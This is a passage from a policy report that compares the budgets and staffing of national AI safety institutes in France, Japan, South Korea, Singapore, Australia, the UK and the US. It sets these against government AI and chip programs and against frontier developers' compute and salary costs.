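The state committed just under €1.3 billion in the strategy's first phase, from 2018 to 2022, nearly half of it for research. For the second phase, from 2023 to 2025, it planned €1.055 billion, a third less than it had announced in 2021.

| Second phase | Planned | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research and higher education | €688 million | 65% |
| AI in devices, energy-efficient AI and trustworthy AI, including INESIA | €221 million | 21% |
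| Generative AI, including computing | €136 million | 13% |
| Adoption by companies | €10 million | 1% |

By 30 June 2025 the state had committed €830 million of this and paid €289 million. It was therefore slow to release other funding as well as INESIA's €36 million. The largest item, €360 million for nine university AI centres, received its first commitments three years after it was announced.

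France's AI strategy is only partly an industrial program, since two-thirds of the planned money was for universities and research. By contrast, much of the public money in the EU's gigafactory plan would buy computing time. The Cour des comptes concluded that the state alone could not pay for the data centres and computing that AI requires, which helps explain why France relies so much on foreign investors.

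The government estimated that it had committed €3.4 billion to AI across all of France 2030 by the end of 2024. A France 2030 report gives a similar figure of €3.3 billion, spread over nearly 700 projects in fields such as health, farming, education and defence. Neither sum should be added to the €1,055 million, which is also France 2030 money.

In June 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced another €655 million for AI, as Ouazi reported in *Intelligence artificielle : Sébastien Lecornu annonce 655 millions d'euros d'investissement* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*, found that the 2027 budget bill, presented on 1 October, had no article on AI and did not clearly include the €655 million. The money could be spread across several ministries' budgets or come from existing funds, so it is safest to label it as announced.

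### The nearest workable comparison

The €109 billion of pledges is about 3,000 times INESIA's €36 million, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Most of the €109 billion would not come from the French state, and the €36 million is planned funding with no stated yearly amount. The €36 million also excludes the salaries that INESIA's four members already pay, which may be the larger part of what France spends on testing AI.

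Comparing INESIA's €36 million with the rest of the second phase is better, because both are public money from the same plan.

| Safety figure | Compared with | Share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| €36 million, planned | €109 billion, pledged | 0.03% | Mostly private money |
| €36 million, planned | €3.4 billion, committed across France 2030 | 1.1% | Compares a plan with commitments |
| €36 million, planned | €1,055 million, planned for 2023 to 2025 | 3.4% | Leaves out members' existing work |
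| Nothing committed by June 2025 | €830 million, committed | 0% | Describes a late start |
| €13.5 million, Inria's program | €655 million, announced | 2.1% | The periods may not match |

The third row is the most useful. The €1,055 million includes INESIA's money. Excluding that money, the government intended in 2025 to spend about 28 times as much on other AI work as on safety. By that June, it had paid nothing to INESIA and €289 million to the rest of the second phase.

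The biggest omission from the comparison is the members' ordinary work. LNE (2025) reports that it has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems and has specialised in the subject for over 15 years. Many of these tests concerned image processing, language processing or robots, and only some would count as safety work in AISI's sense. Estimating the cost of the members' work would require knowing how many people do it. At the €150,000 per person assumed earlier for the AI Office, every ten full-time testers would cost €1.5 million a year, or about 0.5% of the average €280 million a year that the state committed to AI in the second phase.

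The full budgets of the institute's members are not a measure of French spending on AI safety. A Sénat report on the proposed 2026 budget puts the SGDSN's funding, which also covers ANSSI, at €318 million, but most of that pays for ordinary cybersecurity and other national security work. Counting the €200 million cybersecurity plan reported by Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : 130 M€ fléchés vers l'IA défensive* (2026) would also overstate the spending, since using AI to defend networks is different from testing AI models.

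The figures for industrial and compute programs are incomplete too. For example, the second phase leaves out Asgard, a classified military AI supercomputer that cost €600 million, more than half as much as the entire phase.

### For and against a network without a budget

The main argument for INESIA's design is that it let France start with experts it already employed. Inria says it had been working on these subjects with the other three bodies for over a year before the launch, under even older agreements. The government did not have to pass a law, compete with AI companies to hire a whole new team or build a separate administration. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, took well over a year to announce a lead scientific adviser. ANSSI can also use INESIA's results directly in its own security advice.

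Despite those advantages, INESIA took 22 months to publish its first work. Tests that concern national security may remain secret, though, so the delay is weak evidence about how much it did in that time.

The main argument against the network is that outsiders cannot tell how much effort France is making. INESIA has no budget for Parliament to raise or cut, and each agency can move its experts to other work when its own priorities change. A related problem is that the government had named INESIA as the purpose of the unspent €36 million but had no one ready to spend it.

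A lack of money may also limit the institute's testing. Demand for Jean Zay, the public supercomputer that French AI researchers use, was more than five times its capacity in 2025, even after an expansion that more than tripled its power. The Cour des comptes names the evaluation of large language models as one reason for the growing demand. An institute that cannot buy computing time must either get priority access, as AISI has, or rely on its members' machines.

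INESIA's supervision is also a difficulty because one of its two supervisors, the DGE, is responsible for helping French companies grow. The official who coordinates the national AI strategy works there too. If INESIA found serious faults in a French company's model, the DGE would have an interest in playing them down. The SGDSN's involvement reduces that risk, and supporters could reply that tests are more likely to influence industrial policy if the people who make the policy help choose the tests.

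Institut Montaigne's *Pour une autorité française de l'IA*, a think-tank paper that predates INESIA, argued for a dedicated French AI authority. It described evaluation as a minimum safety net that would let the state step in when a risk was unacceptable, even without strict rules. Boero reports that the government is now creating a dedicated AI authority called ARIANE. The auditors instead proposed a general secretariat for AI under the prime minister that would control the budget for all AI policy. That would not by itself give INESIA more money, but one office would decide who spends the €36 million.

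## Japan, South Korea and Singapore: institutes inside host agencies beside chip and AI subsidies

Japan, South Korea and Singapore each placed their safety institute inside an existing organisation whose other work is mostly unrelated to AI safety. Japan publishes enough about its institute's funding to allow a reasonable comparison with its AI program. Singapore's best-known figure dates from 2022, and the South Korean comparison has to start from an estimate.

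### Japan's institute inside IPA

Japan's institute opened in February 2024 with its secretariat in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which changed its English name to Innovation Platform Agency in 2026. Twelve ministries and agencies and five public bodies, including IPA, take part in the institute's work, according to J-AISI (2026). Its executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo.

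The institute had 31 staff in April 2026, according to *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan by Japan's Cabinet Office for strengthening it. Some of them also held posts at IPA or the research institute RIKEN. The institute's funding is spread over several budgets, most of which have no separate line for it.

| Budget | Sum | What it covers | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, supplementary | ¥380 million | The institute | Enacted |
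| Fiscal 2025, initial | ¥600 million | All AI safety work, with the institute at its centre | Enacted |
| Fiscal 2026, request | ¥680 million | Work by the institute and its partners on the security of AI agents, among other things | Proposed |
| Fiscal 2025, supplementary | ¥8.8 billion | Strengthening the institute | Enacted |
| Fiscal 2026, initial | ¥1.1 billion | All AI governance | Enacted |

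Japan's fiscal year begins in April, and the government usually adds a supplementary budget in the autumn or winter, much of which pays for work in the following fiscal year. The initial budget for fiscal 2026 alone therefore badly understates the institute's funding. The Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, a summary of AI spending for that year, allocates about ¥900 million of the ¥1.1 billion for governance to research on generative AI and surveys under the AI law. The remaining ¥200 million or so is too little to cover the ¥680 million in the earlier request, also titled *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. The government probably moved the institute's money into the preceding supplementary budget.

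The Japanese Cabinet Office's list of AI measures in the supplementary budget, *経済対策におけるＡＩ施策について（令和７年度 補正予算）*, includes the institute's ¥8.8 billion in a ¥34.1 billion line that also pays for AI trials at regional banks and for shipbuilding robots.

Part of the money then passes through three public bodies. The Cabinet Office transfers it to the industry ministry, METI, which gives it to IPA as an operating grant, and IPA hires private companies to do the work. Adding up the three bodies' accounts would therefore count the same money three times. METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) describes this arrangement for a project that runs from January 2026 to March 2027. The contractors are to produce a guide and a testing tool for AI agents, three datasets and a program for evaluating models.

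#### How far ¥8.8 billion goes

The Cabinet Office described the institute's budget and staff as overwhelmingly smaller than those of its British and American counterparts, comparing its fiscal 2024 budget of ¥380 million with Britain's £100 million and America's $10 million. The ¥8.8 billion, by contrast, is worth about $59 million or £44 million at the rounded rates the Cabinet Office used in April 2026 (¥150 to the dollar and ¥200 to the pound). That is nearly six times CAISI's yearly appropriation and two-thirds of AISI's £66 million.

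However, Japan's money is a one-off, and most of it will go to outsiders. Even with 60 staff, ¥8.8 billion would be about ¥147 million per person, far more than salaries and office costs. The money also pays for safety research on robots that work alongside people, which the institute is commissioning from a national research laboratory. AISI would not count much of this as testing advanced models.

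The Cabinet Office acknowledged that under earlier budgets the institute mostly published guides for companies. It could not build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself, and it did not check models for backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. The office blamed a shortage of staff and money.

The government wants the institute to have 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi set a longer-term aim of 200, to match Britain. To speed this up, the Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend the institute 13 officials for one or two years. Three of them would handle administration, five would work mainly on guidelines for fields such as health care and robotics, and three on security.

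Because borrowed officials and one-off money are a weak basis for a permanent staff, Japan's governing party proposed that the Cabinet Office and METI give the institute a stable operating grant and that the institute be free to pay specialists more than civil service rates. In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, published in July 2026, the Cabinet Office promises to recruit more technical experts and to evaluate the most capable models for threats to national security.

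The Japanese Cabinet Office's budget request for fiscal 2027 makes safety money harder to separate from industrial money. *令和９年度予算概算要求の概要* (2026) includes ¥100.9 billion to spread AI designed for particular industries. The same budget line covers safety and risk evaluation of high-performance AI, with no separate figure for that work.

### Japan's chip and AI money

In November 2024, the Japanese government announced at least ¥10 trillion of public support for chips and AI through fiscal 2030. About ¥6 trillion was to be subsidies and research contracts, and at least ¥4 trillion financial support such as share purchases and loan guarantees. The government hoped this would lead to ¥50 trillion of public and private investment over ten years, but a comparison with the institute's budget should exclude that figure.

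The plan's yearly budget is easier to use. It was ¥1.2 trillion in fiscal 2026, or about ¥1.5 trillion including the supplementary budget, according to Japan's Ministry of Finance's *令和８年度予算のポイント* (2025). The money comes from a special account for energy policy, so a search of the government's general account would miss it. Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes 1.5-Fold Rise in Industry Min. FY 2026 Budget* (2025) gives the ¥1.2 trillion more precisely as ¥1,239 billion. Of this, ¥387.3 billion is for AI models that can control robots and other machines, and most of the remaining ¥852 billion is for chips.

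The largest recipient is Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make advanced chips in Hokkaido. It plans to mass-produce chips of the 2-nanometre generation, which no Japanese company has done. METI's *第９回 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2026) separates the different kinds of support:

| Form of support | Through fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research contracts | About ¥1.7 trillion | ¥631.5 billion | About ¥300 billion in fiscal 2027 |
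| State purchases of shares | ¥100 billion | ¥150 billion | Depends on progress |
| Private purchases of shares | ¥167.6 billion | Not stated | About ¥1 trillion in total |
| Private loans, partly with state guarantees | None listed | None listed | At least ¥2 trillion |

Officials approve an upper limit on the research contracts each year after outside experts review Rapidus's progress. METI's *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* (2026) shows the limit rising from ¥70 billion in fiscal 2022 to ¥260 billion in 2023 and ¥590 billion in 2024. Including the shares, the state has approved about ¥2.6 trillion in support, roughly nine-tenths of it for research. The government may recover some of this money, because METI's plan also provides for a contribution in kind, in which the state exchanges assets for shares.

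Rapidus is more a chip program than an AI program, though AI companies are among its likely customers. As with the US CHIPS Act, nobody can say in advance what share of the factory's output will be for AI.

#### The comparison for Japan

Japan's AI spending apart from Rapidus totals ¥940.7 billion in the two Cabinet Office lists, with ¥438 billion in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget and ¥502.7 billion in the initial budget for fiscal 2026. The institute's ¥8.8 billion covers about the same period.

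| Step | Program figure | Ratio to the institute's ¥8.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Take the announced total | ¥10 trillion | About 1,140 to 1 |
| Leave out shares and guarantees | ¥6 trillion | 680 to 1 |
| Average over the seven fiscal years from 2024 to 2030 | ¥857 billion a year | 97 to 1 |
| Replace with the AI money budgeted for the same period, without Rapidus | ¥940.7 billion | 107 to 1 |
| Remove the institute's own money | ¥931.9 billion | 106 to 1 |

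The third and fourth rows are similar only by coincidence, since the third is mostly chip money and the fourth contains almost none. The best ratio is 106 to 1, but it probably overstates one year of AI spending because the lists include top-ups to funds that will pay out over several years. It also leaves out whatever IPA and the partner bodies themselves spend on the institute.

Counting all ¥25.1 billion of governance money in the two budgets would lower the ratio to 36 to 1. That total includes funding to counter online disinformation and to help Southeast Asian countries that are writing AI rules.

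### South Korea's institute inside ETRI

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government-funded laboratory. ETRI lists it among many units, including laboratories for AI computing, telecommunications and the metaverse. The institute has its own offices in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. Its three research sections cover policy and international cooperation, risk evaluation, and basic safety research, according to the Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization*.

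No budget for the institute itself is readily available, though the detailed accounts of ETRI or the science ministry may contain one. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported that the institute began with eight people on loan from ETRI, planned to have 18 by January 2025 and would eventually have about 30. It also described a shortage of people for both international work and safety support. An earlier plan, reported in Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*, was to start with ten ETRI employees and staff on loan from other institutes, then add about 20 people after 2025.

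These are plans rather than a current headcount. They suggest an institute about the size of Japan's in early 2026.

#### South Korea's AI budgets and growth fund

South Korea's AI budget for 2026 is 9.9 trillion won, nearly three times the previous year's, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025). The budget will help pay for a national computing centre and for Korean AI models. The science ministry also plans to secure 260,000 advanced chips. Under the agreement Nvidia announced in October 2025, the government would get about 50,000 of these, and Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver would get the rest.

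Research accounts for about a quarter of South Korea's AI budget. In August 2025, the government planned to spend 2.3 trillion won on AI research and development in 2026, according to MLex's *South Korea sets sharp rise in 2026 R&D funding* (2025). It planned to spend another 2.6 trillion won, more than five times the 2025 sum, on spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life, Asia Business Daily reported.

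The South Korean government has proposed 4.1 trillion won for AI research in 2027, an increase of 69.1%, according to Money Today (2026). That increase implies about 2.4 trillion won for 2026. Because the 4.1 trillion won covers only research, comparing it with the 9.9 trillion won for 2026 would wrongly suggest that South Korea was cutting its AI spending by more than half.

The National Growth Fund has the largest headline figure. Asia Business Daily put it at more than 100 trillion won over five years when the government presented its 2026 budget plan, and the government raised it to 150 trillion won the following month. Half is to come from a public fund that borrows with a state guarantee, and half from banks and other private investors. The fund supports several industries, with about 30 trillion won intended for AI and 21 trillion won for chips.

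Most of the fund's money will go into loans, which companies are supposed to repay, and investments, which may earn a return. If, for example, the state eventually lost 5% of the public half, the cost would be 3.75 trillion won, or 750 billion won a year over five years. That annual cost is less than a tenth of the 2026 AI budget, although the fund's announced total is 15 times that budget.

South Korea also helps chipmakers directly, mainly with tax credits and low-interest loans. It announced a 33 trillion won package in April 2025, including about 20 trillion won in such loans. Unlike Japan, it doesn't need to create an advanced chipmaker, since Samsung and SK hynix can finance most of their own factories.

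#### The comparison for South Korea

The institute's cost has to be estimated from its staffing plan. At an assumed 200 million won per person per year, including overheads, 30 people would cost 6 billion won a year.

| Step | Program figure | Ratio to an estimated 6 billion won |
|---|---|---|
| Take the growth fund's announced total | 150 trillion won | 25,000 to 1 |
| Use the AI budget for 2026 instead | 9.9 trillion won | 1,650 to 1 |
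| Count only AI research | 2.3 trillion won | About 380 to 1 |

The last row compares similar kinds of spending, because the institute is a research body. But the ratio depends heavily on the estimate of the institute's cost. If the institute also spent 12 billion won on computing and outside contracts, its annual cost would be 18 billion won and the ratio would fall to 128 to 1. With only 18 staff and no such spending, the ratio would be about 640 to 1.

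### Singapore's institute at the Digital Trust Centre

Singapore's institute grew out of the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which opened in June 2022 with a S$50 million grant to develop technology that helps people and companies trust digital services, such as methods of analysing data without revealing it. The government made the centre its safety institute in May 2024. The centre then took on AI model testing, research on safer model design and work on labelling AI-generated content.

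The Centre for Future Generations pointed out that using an existing organisation did not necessarily slow Singapore down. By September 2024, the country had already tested a frontier model by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The Centre attributed this to work Singapore had begun in 2019. It also noted that the institute had to balance safety against promoting innovation.

The S$50 million is a poor measure of the institute's present budget. The government awarded it for a broader field of research, almost two years before the centre became a safety institute. The centre had certainly spent some of the money by 2024, and the institute may have received other funding since. Readers also cannot tell from the grant how many of the university's researchers work on AI safety.

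Singapore's government announced in its 2024 budget that it would invest more than S$1 billion over five years in AI computing, skills and industry. In January 2026, it announced another program of more than S$1 billion, for public AI research through 2030. The two programs may overlap, and the research program could also pay for safety work. Neither is mainly a chip subsidy. Singapore supports chip research and factories separately, and in 2025 it announced a national facility for making experimental chips.

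The 2024 program averages S$200 million a year. If the grant also covered five years, it averaged S$10 million a year, one-twentieth as much.

Either of two adjustments could double the ratio to 40 to 1. The first is to assume that half of the grant paid for research unrelated to AI models, which would leave the institute's share at S$5 million a year. The second is to add the whole research program of 2026, assuming the two programs don't overlap. Both adjustments together would make the ratio 80 to 1. New funding for the institute would lower it.

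### What a host agency hides

An institute's budget can leave out the cost of shared staff. If, for example, 15 of the 31 people at Japan's institute spent half their time on other duties, the institute would have the equivalent of 23.5 full-time staff, and whether their salaries appeared in its budget would depend on which employer paid them. ETRI and Nanyang Technological University already had buildings and computers, so a new safety team did not have to buy them.

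Safety work can also be attributed to the wrong organization. ETRI spent more than five years developing an international standard for testing AI systems, starting well before South Korea's safety institute opened, so a budget for the institute alone would leave out most of that work. In Japan, the National Institute of Informatics created test data for Japanese language models, which the safety institute shared with other countries under its own name. The safety institute did the same with a testing tool that the electronics company NEC built under contract.

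Using the whole budget of the host agency, IPA, as Japan's safety spending would be a worse mistake, because it would include one of the country's largest industrial subsidies. In August 2025 the government gave IPA the job of investing in chip and AI companies and guaranteeing their debts. IPA first bought shares in Rapidus for the state in February 2026, for ¥100 billion, and Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Invests More in Chipmaker Rapidus* (2026) reported a further purchase of ¥150 billion that June. The June purchase alone was 17 times the ¥8.8 billion for the safety institute, which also passed through IPA.

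The host agencies' other duties can also create conflicts of interest. ETRI develops its own generative AI models, including an image generator, and its safety unit might have to test them. IPA could one day own part of an AI company whose model its institute evaluates. These conflicts are less serious than they would be for a regulator, because the institutes cannot ban a product, but a critical report would still embarrass the host.

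IPA has grown rapidly, and the executive in charge of its planning warned in a presentation that adding new tasks could leave staff, money and information scattered among departments with unclear priorities (俣野 [Matano], 2026, *新しい政策実装ニーズに応える公共機関の経営改革*). IPA created a central planning office in July 2025 to prevent this.

A host still helps a small institute because it can lend experts on the first day, as the member agencies of France's network did, and already has procedures for hiring and contracting. Without ETRI, South Korea's institute would have opened with almost no staff. The arrangement becomes less useful as an institute grows, because the host needs its experts and computers for other work. The simplest way to fix the accounting problem would be a yearly table of the institute's full-time equivalent staff, computing use and outside contracts, including everything the host provides.

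### How reliable the three comparisons are

| Reliability | Country | Best ratio | Evidence for the institute's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Japan | 106 to 1 | An official sum for about the same period as the AI budget |
| Middle | Singapore | 20 to 1 | An official grant from 2022, with an assumed duration and a broader purpose |
| Lowest | South Korea | About 380 to 1 | An estimate from planned staff numbers and an assumed cost per person |

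The budgets cover different things, so these ratios do not show that Singapore gives safety five times the priority that Japan does. Singapore's ratio is low partly because the S$50 million covers more than AI safety, and South Korea's is high partly because the estimate covers only staff and overheads. Japan's ratio would have been far higher, at almost 2,500, if its institute's budget had stayed at the previous year's ¥380 million.

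### Australia

Australia announced its institute in November 2025, and its National AI Plan set aside A$29.9 million for it the following month. If that money covers four years, the institute will have about A$7.5 million a year. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations in May 2026, independent member of parliament Kate Chaney called for up to A$100 million a year. She described this as a rounding error in a A$735 billion federal budget and argued that it could make Australia a leader in a growing industry. A$100 million would be 0.014% of that budget, but almost any research body's funding is a tiny share of government spending. It would also be about 13 times the institute's estimated yearly funding, and a new institute would probably need several years to spend that much well.

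## Safety institutes beside frontier developers' training costs and staff

Some commentators compare safety institutes with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, instead of with government programs. This is a better way to judge whether an institute can keep up, because developers largely determine how much it has to test and they compete with it for engineers. Comparing an institute with an industrial program shows how a government divides its money, but the compute that program pays for may never train a frontier model. The ratio of a developer's spending to AISI's ranges from 5 to 1 to more than 600 to 1, depending on which of the developer's costs a writer uses.

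### What developers spend on compute

The lowest figure is the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model. Developers rarely publish it, so researchers estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run to date, using a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. By July 2026 the record was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) put GPT-4 at about $40 million, so $400 million is a reasonable working figure for one run.

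That figure covers electricity and the part of the chips' value that the run uses up. For example, if a developer uses a cluster for three months of a four-year working life, one-sixteenth of the purchase price counts towards the run. Pricing runs at cloud companies' rental rates gives results about twice as high on average, which the 2024 study considered an overestimate because developers usually own their chips or rent them under private agreements. Buying the machines outright costs far more. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion.

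The $400 million also excludes researchers' pay. When Epoch AI estimated the full cost of developing several models, staff accounted for 29% to 49% of it, hardware for 47% to 67% and energy for the rest. Staff would therefore add roughly 40% to 95% to the cost of hardware and energy. Epoch AI also forecast in 2024 that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing at the same rate. Costs have only about doubled each year since GPT-4, so they may reach that level slightly later.

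Developers spend much more on research computing as a whole than on final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and only about $500 million of that went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and final runs made up about 23% and 12% of it, respectively. None of these sums includes salaries.

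Company filings give the largest figures. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) before selling shares to the public. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion for 2026.

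Anthropic's expense covers both research and running its models for customers. Part of it is rent, since the company gets computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, as Forlini (2026) explains in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The third quarter was unusually expensive. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that the quarter's spending included $5 billion of short-term capacity, which costs much more than capacity bought under multi-year contracts.

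Anthropic's future commitments are less suitable for comparison. Forlini reported up to $567 billion on 26 October. A week later, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported more than $895 billion, about half of it due by the end of 2030. Some of the contracts last 20 years, so dividing the total by an institute's yearly budget would repeat the mistake writers make with governments' announced totals.

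### The ratios

The table compares these costs with AISI's planned £60 million for 2026/27 and the $10 million enacted for CAISI for fiscal year 2026. AISI's £60 million is about $80 million at the exchange rate Hürriyet Daily News used in late October 2026.

| Developer's cost | Sum | What it includes | Ratio to AISI | Ratio to CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One final training run | About $400 million | Use of chips, electricity | 5 to 1 | 40 to 1 |
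| The same run at cloud prices | About $800 million | Rent | 10 to 1 | 80 to 1 |
| OpenAI's research compute, 2024 | About $5 billion | Final runs, experiments, unreleased models | About 60 to 1 | 500 to 1 |
| Anthropic's compute, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $40 billion a year | Research and service to customers | About 500 to 1 | About 4,000 to 1 |
| OpenAI's commitment for 2026 | About $50 billion | All compute | About 620 to 1 | 5,000 to 1 |

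The ratios for a single run understate the gap, because each developer trains several models and does most of its computing before the final run. The last two rows overstate the gap, because a developer needs more chips to serve more customers, but an institute does not have to repeat its tests of a model when more people use it. If half of OpenAI's $50 billion went to research, its research computing would cost about 310 times AISI's budget. The third row compares a 2024 cost with 2026 budgets. Using CSIS's estimate of AISI's 2024 budget would raise that ratio to nearly 80 to 1.

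### What it costs to test one model

An institute doesn't have to train models, so its expenses are closer to the cost of testing them. Official figures for testing costs are hard to find, but the institutes' budgets give an upper limit. CAISI's base budget of $11 million is supposed to produce four published evaluation reports in fiscal year 2027, or $2.75 million each. AISI wrote in its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 models in two years. Its budgets over that period totaled perhaps £115 million, or about £4 million ($5 million) per model. Both figures overstate the cost of testing because the budgets also pay for research, standards work and grants.

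Adding up staff and computing costs gives a lower estimate. Ten technical employees working for six weeks would cost about $400,000 at IFP's rate of $350,000 a year each. Renting the 128 to 512 chips that the Federation of American Scientists thought a secure cluster would need adds $190,000 to $1.5 million for the same six weeks, at the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume. One evaluation would cost roughly $600,000 to $2 million. This estimate leaves out designing new tests, securing the building and paying volunteers for trials that measure how much a model helps people.

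| Assumed cost of testing one model | Share of a $400 million training run | Tests AISI could buy in a year | Tests CAISI could buy in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | 0.15% | 133 | 17 |
| $2 million | 0.5% | 40 | 5 |
| $5 million | 1.25% | 16 | 2 |

Testing 15 major models a year at $2 million each would cost $30 million, which is well under half of AISI's budget but three times CAISI's. AISI can therefore probably afford to test every important release and still do research, while CAISI has to test only some models or run cheaper tests. This difference is easy to miss when the budgets are compared with training costs, because both look tiny beside $40 billion.

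### Staff and pay

The gap in staff is much smaller than the gap in money. AISI had around 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. CAISI's appropriation would pay for about 28 technical staff at IFP's rate.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that annual revenue per employee was about $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $19 billion in the first quarter and $46 billion in the second. Dividing those figures by $14 million implies a staff of between 1,300 and 3,300, or 5 to 13 times as many people as AISI has. Anthropic's spending on compute is about 500 times AISI's budget.

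Most of those employees do not work on safety, and the main developers do not appear to publish how many do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company's staff working on the long-term safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. A year later, AISI had 90 technical employees, three times the higher number. But Kokotajlo used a narrow definition, and a count that included people who build filters against misuse, test models before release or investigate abusive accounts would be much larger. OpenAI has also grown since then.

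Safety institutes and frontier developers differ more in pay than in staff numbers. The table gives advertised or budgeted salaries, excluding the shares companies give their staff and the pensions governments provide.

| Post | Yearly salary |
|---|---|
| AISI technical staff, 2025 advertisements | £65,000 to £145,000 (about $87,000 to $195,000) |
| CAISI technical posts in the 2027 budget request | About $144,000 to $169,000 |
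| Anthropic researchers who study models' internal workings, 2025 advertisement | $315,000 to $560,000 |
| OpenAI's head of preparedness, December 2025 advertisement | $555,000 |

An institute could close much of the pay gap, though not the compute gap, if its government allowed it to. Paying each of AISI's 90 technical employees an extra $200,000 would cost $18 million a year, a little over a fifth of its budget. The same raise for 28 people at CAISI would cost $5.6 million, more than half of its appropriation, so CAISI would need either more money or fewer staff. Civil service pay rules are also an obstacle, and even these raises would not match the value of shares in a fast-growing company.

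Both institutes have nevertheless hired senior people from the companies. AISI recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI. In 2024 the US institute hired Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. Some researchers evidently accept lower pay to do public work, get access to secret information or study several companies' models. But these three are well known, and their choices may not be typical of engineers with financial commitments and competing offers.

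Some departures have causes besides pay, such as the firing of a CAISI director in April 2026. Developers also lose safety staff. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's long-term safety team, resigned in May 2024 after disagreements about the company's priorities and joined Anthropic. OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

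Founders Pledge, which advises donors and made five grants in this area in the first half of 2026, describes CAISI, AISI and the EU's AI Office as small teams that need outside experts even to fulfil their basic mandates. It has an interest in showing that donations are useful, but CAISI's staffing supports its point. With fewer than 30 technical staff, CAISI can hardly employ many specialists in each of biology, chemistry, cyberattacks and model deception.

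### The State of AI Report's comparison

The best-known comparison of safety spending with developers' spending comes from *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025), a yearly survey by the investment firm Air Street Capital. According to the launch essay, *The State of AI 2025* (Air Street Press, 2025), 11 major American safety organisations would spend $133 million in 2025, less than frontier developers spend in a day.

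The $133 million excludes the British AISI and presumably the companies' own safety teams. The essay does not name the 11 organisations or specify which company costs are included. AISI's budget for that financial year was £66 million (about $89 million), two-thirds of the American total, so including foreign institutes would have changed the comparison noticeably.

The claim about a single day originally held only for several companies together, or for a broad definition of their spending. Anthropic spent about $13 million a day on compute in the first half of 2025, so $133 million would have covered about ten days. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending about $108 million a day, and OpenAI's commitment for the year averages $137 million a day. The claim is therefore now true of OpenAI by itself, if the safety organisations' spending has stayed the same.

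*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes an attempt in spring 2026, for the training program MATS, to estimate the staff and yearly spending of every organisation working on AI safety. The notes call the count a snapshot taken just before a "flood" of new funding. MATS was expected to publish the results later in the year, and they should be a better basis for comparison than figures for 11 organisations in one country.

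### Why a tester can spend less, and where it can't

The usual reply to these ratios is that a tester does not need to match a developer's budget. About nine-tenths of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to work other than final training runs, and a tester does not have to repeat the failed experiments or the final runs. It can also use the same test on every company's models. Similarly, an accounting firm spends far less auditing a company than the company spends on its business.

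This reply is convincing about compute but assumes that the tester can examine the model properly. A company's accountants have a legal right to see its records, whereas AISI and CAISI depend on agreements with developers, such as AISI's research memorandum with Google DeepMind. A developer that shares a model can still limit which version the testers see, or whether they can switch off its safeguards.

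An institute can test open-weight models without permission, because anyone can download them. AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as capable in cyber tests as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If a developer refused access to a closed model, an institute could still estimate its cyber capabilities from open-weight models, but only months after its release. The institute would learn little about the closed model's safeguards.

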